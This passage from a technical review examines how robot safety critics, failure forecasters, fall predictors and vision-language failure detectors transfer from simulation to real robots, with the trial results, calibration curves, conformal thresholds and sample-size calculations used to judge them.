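One possible reason is that these drops are hard to predict. Chuang and colleagues report that an object in an apparently stable grasp can suddenly slip after a barely visible change in the finger motion. A critic-based filter has to detect the danger before it acts. The correction policy adjusts every action slightly, so it can keep the grip firmer throughout without identifying the dangerous moment.

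The training conditions also favoured the correction policy. Its critic received privileged information, while the reachability critic received only the inputs available on the real hand. The reachability critic was also trained with a different algorithm and fewer simulated hands in parallel. The comparison is therefore good evidence against this critic but weaker evidence against critics in general. Nobody ran the critic-based filters on the real hand.

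### Other tests of the robot hand

The filter was less useful in tasks unlike those it was trained on. In one test with motion capture, the goals came from a region 1.5 times as large in each direction, and some may have been physically impossible to reach. The hand reached 149 of 200 goals without the filter and 124 with it, and it dropped the wineglass twice in each case. In another test, the hand had to spin the lightbulb while holding it at a target angle. It never dropped the bulb, with or without the filter, but with the palm up the filter reduced the average from 1.24 turns per goal to 0.74.

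Chuang and colleagues also built longer tasks around the depth policy, using scripted arm movements and a weaker filter setting.

| Task | Completed, no filter | Completed, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the duck and place it upright | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Screw in the lightbulb until it lights | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pick up the wineglass, flip it and flip it back | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These samples are small, and the scripted movements caused some of the failures. Still, the robot did no better with the filter on any of the three tasks. Neither the policy nor the filter was trained on picking an object up from a table, so the filter's corrections there were probably close to guesses.

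The filter seemed to help when the arm swung the hand through large angles for 30 seconds, a motion that was also new to the filter. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 32 of 40 without the filter. But in three of the ten filtered trials with the lightbulb held high above the palm, the fingers barely moved. The bulb stayed in the hand but stopped rotating, although the task required it to rotate.

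A filter can always prevent drops by keeping the hand still. In simulation, Chuang and colleagues tried a version that penalised corrections differently, which lowered the duck's drop rate to 1.3 percent, but the hand reached only 21.7 percent of its goals. Holding still can explain very little of the lightbulb result in the main real trial, because the hand still reached 292 of 300 goals. It may explain more of the result with the duck, which needed the largest corrections and lost the most goals. Running the ordinary policy more slowly, without a filter, would have shown how much of the benefit comes from gentler movement alone.

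### Forecasting a failed insertion

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a learned failure prediction on a real robot in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*. The robot has to fit a wrench over a nut, turn the nut, lift the wrench and repeat. The wrench opening is only 1 to 2 mm wider than the nut, and the nut can rotate when the wrench touches it. Failure means running out of time before the wrench is on. This is less serious than breaking an object, but the method is close to a safety critic.

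A small neural network uses the recent positions of the wrench relative to the nut to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed before the time limit. When the estimate falls too low, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again. The network estimates success for the whole attempt and doesn't compare possible next actions, so it could trigger a switching filter but couldn't guide a search among those actions.

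Liu and colleagues trained the forecaster on 10,000 simulated attempts. They randomised the wrench's starting position by up to 1 cm sideways and its angle by up to 10 degrees. They also added errors of up to 2 mm and 10 degrees to the measured pose to imitate the real tracking system, which estimates poses from a colour and depth camera. They repeated failed examples until there were as many failures as successes, so the forecaster's raw output overstates the chance of failure.

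The real trials had two controls, one in which the robot never retried and one in which it retried after a fixed time without using the camera to judge the attempt. Liu and colleagues set that time to the point where an unfinished attempt in simulation had less than a 20 percent chance of success. Each version made 50 attempts on each of three nut sizes. Training had used only the largest size. In the table, "retried" is the share of successful attempts that included a retry.

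| Nut | Success, no retries | Success, timer | Success, forecaster | Retried, timer | Retried, forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 94% | 100% | 100% | 14% | 8% |
| Middle | 92% | 96% | 100% | 27% | 14% |
| Smallest | 92% | 94% | 96% | 13% | 2% |

In 150 attempts under each condition, the robot failed 11 times without retries, 5 times with the timer and twice with the forecaster. More than half of the improvement from 11 failures to 2 came from being able to retry at all, since the timer, which served as a control, cut failures to 5. The remaining difference between 5 and 2 is small enough to be chance. The forecaster had a clearer advantage in interrupting fewer successful attempts, triggering retries in about 8 percent of them, compared with about 18 percent for the timer. The robot also finished sooner with the forecaster for all three sizes.

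Small differences in reliability matter when a robot repeats a task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of successes before the first failure is

$$\mathbb{E}(N)=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the smallest nut, this gives 11.5 successes at a 92 percent success rate and 24 at 96 percent. Liu and colleagues say these values match what they saw when the robot attempted 20 insertions in a row. The match may be partly luck, because each rate comes from only 50 attempts, with four failures in the first case and two in the second.

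A second forecaster, which predicted success within the next 30 control steps, performed about as well in simulation but was not tested on the real robot. The real controller ran at a different rate from the simulated one, so 30 steps covered a different amount of time. Defining the horizon in seconds would have avoided the problem.

The choice of coordinates had a larger effect than either forecaster. An earlier method, which described the wrench's pose relative to the robot, succeeded with the largest nut in 82.8 percent of simulated attempts but only 30 percent of real ones. The new policy, which describes the pose relative to the nut, succeeded in 93.2 percent of simulated attempts and 94 percent of real ones. The forecaster uses the same relative poses, which probably helped its predictions transfer too.

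### Humanoid falls

A predictor has much less time when a humanoid robot falls. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to recognise when a fall has become unavoidable. A second policy then controls the fall to protect the robot's head, hands and motors. The predictor was built for a real Unitree G1, a full-size humanoid, and Ju and colleagues used a retrained version for comparison in their simulated tests.

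The training data began with real falls. From hardware experiments, Meng and colleagues identified six causes and reproduced each one in simulation:

| Cause | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Noise 2 to 10 times the level used to train the walking policy |
| External force | A sudden change in torso speed of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
| Foot slip | A horizontal kick of 1 m/s, in a random direction, to the foot on the ground |
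| Foot trip | Unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and action |
| Wrong physics | Joint stiffness and damping from 0.2 to 3 times normal, and a centre of mass shifted by 10 cm |

Each simulated run combined one to three of these causes, in proportion to how often they had occurred together on the real robot. This targeted sampling avoids the implausible disturbances that an unrestricted search can find. The researchers produced 81,920 runs and kept a fifth of them for validation.

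The researchers left the doubtful part of each run unlabelled because it is hard to say when a stumble becomes an unavoidable fall. If the robot hits the ground after 3 seconds, the first 2 seconds count as safe and the last 0.1 seconds as falling. The 0.9 seconds in between don't affect training. This makes false alarms less likely during stumbles that the robot can still correct, but the predictor only has to recognise a fall 100 milliseconds before impact. That may be enough time to pull in an arm, but it is too late to regain balance.

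On the robot, the predictor uses only joint readings and a sensor that measures tilt and rotation, and it runs in less than half a millisecond. Compared with unprotected falls, Meng and colleagues report 68.3 percent lower peak contact forces, 78.4 percent lower peak joint torques and 99.3 percent fewer collisions involving fragile parts. The robot's own sensors don't measure contact forces, so the force figure must come from simulation or outside instruments. All three figures combine the effects of the predictor and the protective policy, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement depends on good predictions.

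They also report a false positive rate below 0.1 percent in real use. Whether that is low enough depends on the unit. One false positive per thousand walks would be excellent, but one per thousand control steps, at 50 steps a second, would make the robot drop to the ground every 20 seconds. The rate also doesn't measure how many failures the predictor misses, since a predictor that never raised an alarm would have a false positive rate of zero.

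Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, took a different approach on the same model of robot. A single policy trained in simulation tries to keep the robot upright, softens the fall if it can't, and then stands the robot up again. Its inputs are images from a depth camera on the robot's head and recent joint and motion readings. In training, the researchers varied the terrain, friction and starting pose, pushed the robot, briefly disabled some joints and corrupted the depth images.

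Azulay and colleagues ran real fall tests of a policy that uses a camera, with no learned critic involved. They kept the policy switched off until the robot had tilted 20 degrees, so that every trial would include a real fall. They pushed the robot on flat ground, off a raised platform and towards stairs, with five trials for each setting, and compared the policy with one trained without the camera. Both policies recovered reliably from forward and backward pushes on flat ground. After sideways pushes and diagonal pushes towards stairs, the policy with the camera recovered more often without dangerous contact to the upper body.

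This is evidence that a recovery policy, which every switching filter needs, can transfer from simulation. It also shows that a fixed tilt angle can work as a trigger. To test a fall predictor directly, researchers could give two robots the same recovery policy and trigger it with the predictor on one and a tilt angle on the other, as Liu and colleagues did with their timer.

### What each trial measured

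| Trial | Learned component on the robot | Accuracy of predictions on the robot | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Correction policy | No predictions to measure | Drops and goals reached | Same goals without the filter |
| Liu and colleagues | Success forecaster | Not measured | Successful insertions and retries | No retries, and retries on a timer |
| Meng and colleagues | Fall predictor and protective policy | False alarm rate | Forces, torques and collisions | Unprotected falls |
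| Azulay and colleagues | Recovery policy | No predictions to measure | Recoveries and dangerous contacts | Policy without a camera |

Two trials provide the best evidence of fewer failures. Chuang and colleagues have far more data, and both versions attempted the same goals, so an easier set of goals can't explain the reduction in drops. Liu and colleagues have only 150 attempts per version, but their timer is the only control that separates the value of a prediction from the value of the response it triggers. Neither trial measured how often a prediction came true.

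It is difficult to measure how often a safety filter intervenes unnecessarily while it is running, because each intervention hides what would have happened without it. If the filter makes a robot lift its wrench off a nut and the next attempt succeeds, nobody can tell whether the first attempt would have failed, so the intervention could have been a rescue or a false alarm.

The predictor has to run without intervening while someone records its predictions and what actually happens. The unfiltered half of the hand trial would have suited this, since it contains 2,400 goals and 104 drops. For the rubber duck with motion capture, Chuang and colleagues had a reachability critic that needs only the real hand's inputs. But the duck was dropped only 7 times in 300 goals in that setup, which is enough to reveal a critic that misses most drops but far too few to check its calibration.

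## Failure detectors that work from camera images

The real-robot trials of safety components rarely measured whether predictions were correct, but such measurements exist for a related kind of model, the image-based failure detector. This is usually a vision-language model that takes camera images of an attempt and the written instruction, then judges whether the attempt succeeded. It often gives a reason, such as "the gripper missed the handle".

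Unlike a safety critic, a detector of this kind doesn't score proposed actions. At step 35 of the glass rollout, a critic should score braking differently from continuing to move. A detector typically flags the failure after step 47, when the glass is already on its side, so it can trigger a second attempt but can't prevent the first fall.

Many of these detectors are trained on simulated failures and then tested on real recordings, which mainly tests whether the visual part of that training transfers. A critic that uses a camera has to recognise the same objects and contacts before it can predict anything, and poor vision probably caused many of the robot hand's wineglass drops. If the detectors transfer poorly, camera-based critics may also transfer poorly, but good results from the detectors would not establish that a critic's predictions about friction and force hold on a real robot.

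### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test has 20 recordings, 10 of successes and 10 of failures, and success counts as the "positive" class. Recall is the share of real successes that the detector labels as successes. Precision is the share of recordings labelled as successes that really are. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

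| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes labelled correctly | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Failures labelled correctly | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| F1, success as positive | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| F1, failure as positive | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Detector B has the higher accuracy, but its F1 is lower because it rejects most of the successes. If failure is the positive class instead, it has the higher F1. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which class the researchers counted as positive.

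### I-FailSense on real recordings

The same reversal affects the clearest test of simulated training, *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025). To create failure examples, *I-FailSense* took successful recordings of a simulated arm from the CALVIN benchmark and gave half of them a wrong instruction of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a recording in which the arm lifts the red one. The detector has to notice that the robot competently did the wrong task.

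The detector uses a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, adapted to these examples, and small classifiers then trained on the model's internal layers. It combines their outputs by voting. With one camera, it was right 91 percent of the time on new recordings from the same simulated benchmark.

The real-robot test used 276 examples from DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations, and again half had the wrong instruction. The table gives the results with two cameras. Its counts and last column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

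| Training of the small classifiers | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures caught | F1, success | F1, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51% | 103 of 138 | 39 of 138 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Simulated only | 62% | 44 of 138 | 127 of 138 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Simulated and real | 68% | 71 of 138 | 118 of 138 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Real only | 74% | 96 of 138 | 109 of 138 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

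Training only in simulation raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but F1 fell because recall dropped from 0.75 to 0.32. Grislain and colleagues count success as the positive class, so the low recall means the detector rejected many successes (94 of 138). It caught 92 percent of the failures, which contradicts their conclusion that a detector trained this way struggles to recognise real failures. On a working robot, it would raise a false alarm after about two in three successful attempts.

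Classifiers trained only on real recordings did best, and adding simulated recordings made the result worse. The difference between those two versions is 16 recordings, so it could partly be chance, but the order was the same with one camera. All three trained versions kept the earlier adaptation to simulated data, and without a version that skipped it, it is unclear whether that adaptation helped or hurt the real-only classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL, a larger general-purpose model with no training on these failures, scored 75 percent, about the same as the best version.

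The simulation-trained detector's bias towards answering "failure" also weakens Grislain and colleagues' claim that it generalises well. It caught 89 percent of 400 failures from a different simulated environment, but that test contained no successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100 percent.

### AHA and FailSafe

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024), an older project, reported more favourable transfer from simulation. The team started from scripted successes in 79 simulated tasks and altered individual steps. Their program left the gripper open, loosened its grip partway, shifted or rotated the hand, changed the order of steps or switched the target object. They used the simulator's success test to find changes that made the task fail. The resulting 49,000 examples each pair images with a question and a written answer.

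All of the robot failures in training were simulated. To preserve the original 13-billion-parameter model's general knowledge, the researchers also trained it on 665,000 question-and-answer examples about ordinary images and 100,000 examples of locating objects.

The real-robot test was RoboFail, a set of failures by a UR5 arm in seven tasks. AHA answered 64.3 percent correctly, compared with 57.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt. The published scores are consistent with a test of only 56 examples, which would make AHA's lead four correct answers. Three other models scored exactly zero, which is unlikely unless every example is a failure, so the test probably didn't measure false alarms.

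AHA scored 100 percent on failures from a second simulator and 64.3 percent on the real images in RoboFail. Much of this drop may come from RoboFail being a harder test rather than from a sim-to-real gap, because GPT-4o also fell from 97.1 to 57.1 percent between the same two tests.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) came closer to run-time use with *FailSafe*. They shifted or rotated a simulated arm's target pose, or temporarily froze the arm, and kept the runs in which the task failed. For each failure they also searched for a corrective movement, and stored it only if a replay with that movement succeeded. The detector examines the scene every 10 steps and, if it finds a problem, outputs a movement for the arm.

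FailSafe correctly distinguished failures from successes in 90.9 percent of 1,712 simulated examples. GPT-4o scored 70 percent, which is worse than always answering "failure", since failures made up about 76 percent of the test. FailSafe's corrections raised one weak policy's average success over three simulated tasks from 14.7 to 37.3 percent. The detector also helped with new camera angles, new objects and a different arm, but Lin and colleagues report no score on real recordings, so FailSafe is not evidence of transfer to real robots.

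### Guardian and the mixture of training data

The strongest positive result comes from *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which trained a detector on both simulated and real images. It simulated failures much as AHA did, by making the arm miss its grasp, leave the gripper open, take the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place. To create failures from real recordings of successful tasks, it either changed only the instruction, so that the recording no longer matched it, or replaced the final image with the first, so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. It also generated faulty task plans, such as ones with a missing step. The full training set has about 31,000 examples.

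Their detector has 8 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are its accuracies at judging executed steps on three sets of real images it had not trained on:

| Test | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% |

UR5-Fail is the most realistic of these for a working robot, because its failures are mistakes a policy made on its own. It is also the one where Guardian only matched GPT-4o.

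Pacaud and colleagues then trained the same model on each data source separately. Each score below is the average of the model's scores for judging plans and for judging executed steps, except on RoboVQA, which has no plans.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Real only | 71% | 68% | 77% | 72% |
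| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% | 82% |

Training on simulated or real data alone didn't help much, and simulated data alone made the model clearly worse on RoboVQA. Training on both raised the average by 11 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the combined set is about 1.7 times as large as the simulated set and 2.4 times as large as the real one. A fair test would have used the same number of examples in each case.

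Guardian also improved a real robot's performance. A UR5 arm attempted three tasks, and Guardian could trigger replanning or a retry of a step up to three times. In half the runs, a person disturbed the scene by moving or swapping an object.

| Detector | Undisturbed runs completed | Disturbed runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
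| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained model is a useful control because it could also trigger retries. Its errors made the robot succeed less often when nothing had gone wrong, while Guardian's retries helped in both conditions.

### Why the studies disagree

Including real data in training is the explanation with the most direct support. *I-FailSense* and *Guardian* each kept its model fixed and varied the training data, and in both, training only on simulated failures gave poor results on real images. Training on simulated data as well as real data hurt results in *I-FailSense* but helped a great deal in *Guardian*.

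The type of failure may account for that difference. In *I-FailSense*, the simulated and real failures were both swapped instructions, so simulation added no new kind of mistake. In *Guardian*, simulation added missed grasps and open grippers, which can't be created by rewriting the instruction of a successful recording. Neither study tested this explanation by adding one type of failure at a time.

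Some types of failure are harder to detect than others. Across simulated and real tests, Guardian caught 96 percent of steps in which nothing had changed and 89 percent of imprecise grasps or pushes, but only 61 percent of cases where an object ended up in the wrong position or state. Any of these detectors will score lower on a test with many subtle placement errors.

The size of the pretrained model also matters. Pacaud and colleagues trained several models on the same failures. Guardian scored 86 percent on RoboFail, while a small classifier attached to an image-recognition network scored 42 percent, but these models differ in design as well as size. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests the effect of size more cleanly by comparing three general-purpose models from one family. The models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69, respectively.

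Those scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures caught, so a detector that always gives the same answer gets 0.5. *FailBench* collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real, and about three quarters of its failures happened naturally. The results are a serious challenge to the whole approach:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
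|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, general-purpose | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, general-purpose | 0.69 |
| Guardian | 0.63 |
| RoboFAC, trained mainly on simulated failures | 0.51 |
| I-FailSense, trained in simulation | 0.50 |

Guardian beat GPT-4o on two of its own three tests of executed steps but lost to it here. All five specialised detectors also scored below the general models they started from, so failure training had made them worse at this broader test. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that artificial failures can contain traces of how they were made. A detector might learn, for example, that two identical images mean failure, which is true in Guardian's edited recordings but does not help it detect a peg that stops just short of its hole. Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the loss, since Guardian trained on images from before and after a single step, while many of these sources supply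 a video of a whole attempt.

Visual realism is the hardest explanation to assess. When Pacaud and colleagues examined Guardian's mistakes on real images, they found that between 68 and 93 percent began with a wrong description of the scene rather than faulty reasoning about it. That makes a visual gap plausible, but no ablation in these studies changed the rendering, or randomised colours and lighting, while keeping the failures the same. Results from *FailBench* suggest that realism isn't the main limit. The detectors did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, not even general-purpose models trained on vast numbers of real images.

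### Failure videos from a learned world model

If simulated images look wrong and real failures are scarce, a developer can generate failure videos with a world model that has learned from real recordings. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, do this for a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it:

1. Adapt a general video model to 66 real episodes, 29 of which contain failures, so that it can generate video from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements.
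2. Take the movements from a recorded failure, such as opening the gripper too early.
3. Insert them into a successful recording of a different scene, and have the model generate what the cameras would show.
4. Label the generated video by what happens in it, and discard unusable clips.

From 108 attempts, 75 failure clips were selected. The reel failed in the intended way in 69 of them and in a different way in the other six. Labelling every video with its intended failure would have made up to 39 of the 108 labels wrong.

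They trained one detector on the real episodes and another on the same episodes plus the 75 clips, then tested both on a separate real recording session. Average precision summarises precision over all alarm thresholds.

| Training data | Failures detected | Average precision | Clean episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

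The improvement is promising, but it amounts to only five more failures caught. Even if the second detector also caught every failure the first one did, chance would produce such a one-sided difference about once in 16 times. Another detector trained only on real data, with fewer failure-free examples and for less time, caught only 21 failures, so ordinary training choices made a larger difference than the generated clips. Santhosh and colleagues also corrected labels and excluded some recordings after inspecting false alarms, which can make the final counts look better than they would on untouched data.

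The method can't guarantee correct labels the way a simulator can, because a world model stores no position for the reel that a program could check. The label has to come from judging the video. In *FailureGen*, several vision-language models propose and review the labels, and people then check the clips. The human check is the stronger safeguard, because such models often misjudged real attempts in *FailBench*.

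*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) relies more on automatic checks for its 120,000 generated examples. One network estimates the arm's movement from the video and compares it with the command. Another rejects impossible joint positions and speeds, and a point tracker checks for visual jumps. The only check on whether the intended failure took place is a vision-language model, which can compare the generated example with the successful original. None of these checks can show that a real object would have slipped.

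An image-based detector may not be affected much if a generated video shows the wrong outcome for a movement. If the video convincingly shows a reel falling on the table, "dropped" is the right label, even if the real reel would have landed in the bin. But a safety critic has to learn which movements cause failures. If the world model gets the contact wrong, the critic learns a false connection between the movement and the outcome, and even careful labelling of the video won't reveal the error. Finding out how often this happens would require repeating a sample of the transferred movements on the real robot and comparing the results with the generated videos.

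## Checking and correcting the critic with real data

A safety critic learns its failure probabilities from a simulator, so they can only be as accurate as the simulator's failure rates. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three vision-language-action policies in simulation and on a Franka arm. The simulated runs predicted how often each policy would finish its task on the real arm, but were almost no help in predicting how often it would break a safety rule. Developers therefore need real data to check a critic's probabilities and, where necessary, correct them.

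### Simulated and real violation rates

ManiGuard is a benchmark of 200 household tasks with written safety rules, such as not toppling or dropping anything. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real runs in two scenes, one where the arm retrieves an object from crowded tableware and one where it opens a drawer. They also tested a changed version of each scene, recolouring the target object in half the runs and moving the objects in the other half. They ran each of the twelve combinations of policy and scene 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot.

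Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation. For violations there was almost no correlation (0.09). The table shows how many runs out of 30 had a violation.

| Scene | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real | π0, simulated | π0, real | GR00T N1.6, simulated | GR00T N1.6, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
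| Clutter, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, original | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 4 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

In the changed clutter scenes, the simulator recorded no violations in 90 runs, while the real robot broke a rule in 53 of 90 runs (59 percent). A critic calibrated to the simulated runs would output a probability near 0 for these scenes. The earlier correction for the share of failures in training can't fix this error, because it needs the real failure rate as an input.

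The simulator also recorded no violations in more than 5,000 other clutter runs, including runs by policies that rarely finished the task. A critic trained on those runs would have no failures to learn from. Peng and colleagues don't explain why there were no violations. The simulated tableware may be too stable, or the automatic rule may count fewer events as violations than a person watching the real robot would.

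The changed drawer scenes have a different problem, a reversed ranking of policies, which rescaling a critic's probabilities can't repair. The policy with the fewest violations in simulation had the most in reality, and the policy with the most in simulation had the fewest in reality.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about critics. It compares the violation rates of whole policies, and a critic might still rank two actions in the same scene correctly even when those rates are wrong. With only twelve combinations, the 95 percent interval for the violation correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is possible. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and the robot's operator judged the real violations by eye.

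### Measuring the critic on the robot

The developer can measure a critic directly by recording its predictions with the safety filter off. Old recordings also work if they contain the sensor data the critic needs, but testing whether the critic can choose between two actions requires paired trials.

The developer can also stage harmless failures. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a policy to spill rice and used it to control a Franka arm as it tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. A world model predicted the chance of a spill over the next 16 steps, and the robot carried out the first eight regardless of the prediction.

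In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the model that used only a camera predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once. Both models learned from 650 real recordings, so this is evidence about missing sensor information, not about transfer from simulation.

The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, and the camera couldn't see inside it. A calibrated camera-only model should therefore predict a spill probability of about 0.5 for a tilt that always spills a full bottle. The hidden contents probably explain only part of the error.

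A test of whether the model could recognise spills would have missed this problem, because a simple classifier using the camera model's internal features was 99.4 percent accurate at identifying spills that had already happened.

In a second task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A classifier using camera images was 87 percent accurate, but its balanced accuracy was 63 percent. The robot failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials when its filter was based on the camera-only model, but succeeded every time when the filter also used a heat camera.

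Staged failures show how many dangers the critic misses. To measure calibration, the developer also needs ordinary runs, with situations in the same proportions as the robot will meet at work. The developer groups the critic's predictions by size and compares each group's average prediction with its share of failures. A plot of these pairs is called a calibration curve, and a calibrated critic's curve follows the diagonal.

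Suppose 400 pushes near a plastic glass, each from a separate run, give these results:

| Predicted probability | Pushes | Average prediction | Falls | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 300 | 0.02 | 9 | 3% | 1–6% |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 60 | 0.10 | 15 | 25% | 15–38% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 0.30 | 18 | 60% | 41–77% |
| Above 0.5 | 10 | 0.70 | 9 | 90% | 55–100% |

The critic ranks the groups correctly but predicts 28 falls when there were 51. In the two middle groups, the real odds of a fall are at least three times the predicted odds. Multiplying all the predicted odds by 3 would remove most of the error, though it would slightly overstate the risk of the safest pushes. With this correction, a filter meant to intervene at a real failure probability of 0.1 needs a threshold of about 0.036 on the critic's original output.

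### Setting a threshold from real failures

Conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold that works even if the critic's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the developer stages 39 falls of the plastic glass. For each fall, the developer records the critic's output at the last step when braking would still have worked. To miss at most a share α of future falls, the developer sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* recorded outputs, where

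$$k=\lfloor \alpha\,(n+1)\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For α = 0.1 and *n* = 39, *k* is 4. If the four lowest outputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.11, the threshold is 0.11, and the filter intervenes at any output of 0.11 or more.

This works because, if the next fall resembles the first 39, the critic's output for it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the fall only if that output is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/40, or 10 percent. Limiting misses to 5 percent requires at least 19 recorded failures, and limiting them to 1 percent requires at least 99.

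The 10 percent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 39 falls the developer might have collected. About one set in seven would give a threshold that misses more than 15 percent of falls.

Developers also need to know which error the procedure limits. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes methods that limit false alarms from those that limit missed failures, and notes that the second kind needs unsafe examples. Xu and colleagues set their anomaly detector's alarm limit from successful runs, so it controls only false alarms. A threshold set from failures can limit missed failures, but if the critic is poor, the threshold may have to be so low that the robot keeps stopping. Conformal calibration made Kim and colleagues' rice-pouring robot safer but also more cautious.

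The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases, an assumption called exchangeability. The guarantee doesn't cover a wineglass if the threshold was set with a plastic tumbler, or a dim kitchen if it was set in a bright laboratory. The filter can also break the assumption by steering the robot into new situations.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) deals with that last problem by collecting its calibration runs with the filter on. It keeps only one random state from each run, because neighbouring states are too similar to count as separate samples. It then simulates the fallback policy from that state to find the safety value the system actually achieves.

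On a real robot, the developer could instead trigger the fallback at a random moment in each run and record whether it prevents the failure. These trials would test the fallback as well as the critic.

### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

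$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean record of 300 trials therefore limits the failure rate to about 1 percent, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Each failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Trials for a 1% limit | Trials for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,290 |

At two minutes per trial, including the reset, 300 trials take 10 hours and 3,000 take 100. Smaller tests give little information about rare failures. In ManiGuard's original clutter scene, two policies had no violations in 30 real runs, but a true rate of almost 10 percent could produce that result.

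These numbers are too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the developer runs 30 trials on each of ten tables, and whether the glass falls depends only on the table's friction. All 30 trials on a table would have the same outcome, so the developer would effectively have only ten observations. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for new tables would be about 26 percent.

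Usually the trials on one table are similar without being identical. A common rough correction replaces *n* with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of trials per table and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same table. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77 independent ones, which raises the limit from 1 to almost 4 percent. One trial on each of 77 tables would be just as informative, so it is usually better to add tables than repetitions. If the robot will only ever work at those ten tables, however, repeated trials there are what the developer needs.

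The count also applies only to the version tested. If the developer retrains the critic, changes its threshold or replaces the nominal policy, the earlier failure-free trials no longer provide an upper bound on the new system's failure rate.

### A check on recorded data before deployment

Another check uses far less real data and doesn't require any failures. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, run recordings from the real robot through several critics and refuse to deploy the new policy if the critics disagree too much. Their method, UARL, has these steps:

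1. Record some runs on the real robot with an existing policy that is known to be safe.
2. Train a new policy and a group of critics in a simulator that varies one property, such as the robot's mass, over a narrow range.
3. Simulate a wider range as well, and train each critic to miss its usual target on that data, so that the critics disagree about unfamiliar conditions.
4. Compute the variance of the critics' outputs on the real recordings. If it exceeds a limit set from familiar simulated runs, widen the training range, train further and check again.
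5. Deploy the policy once the variance is below the limit.

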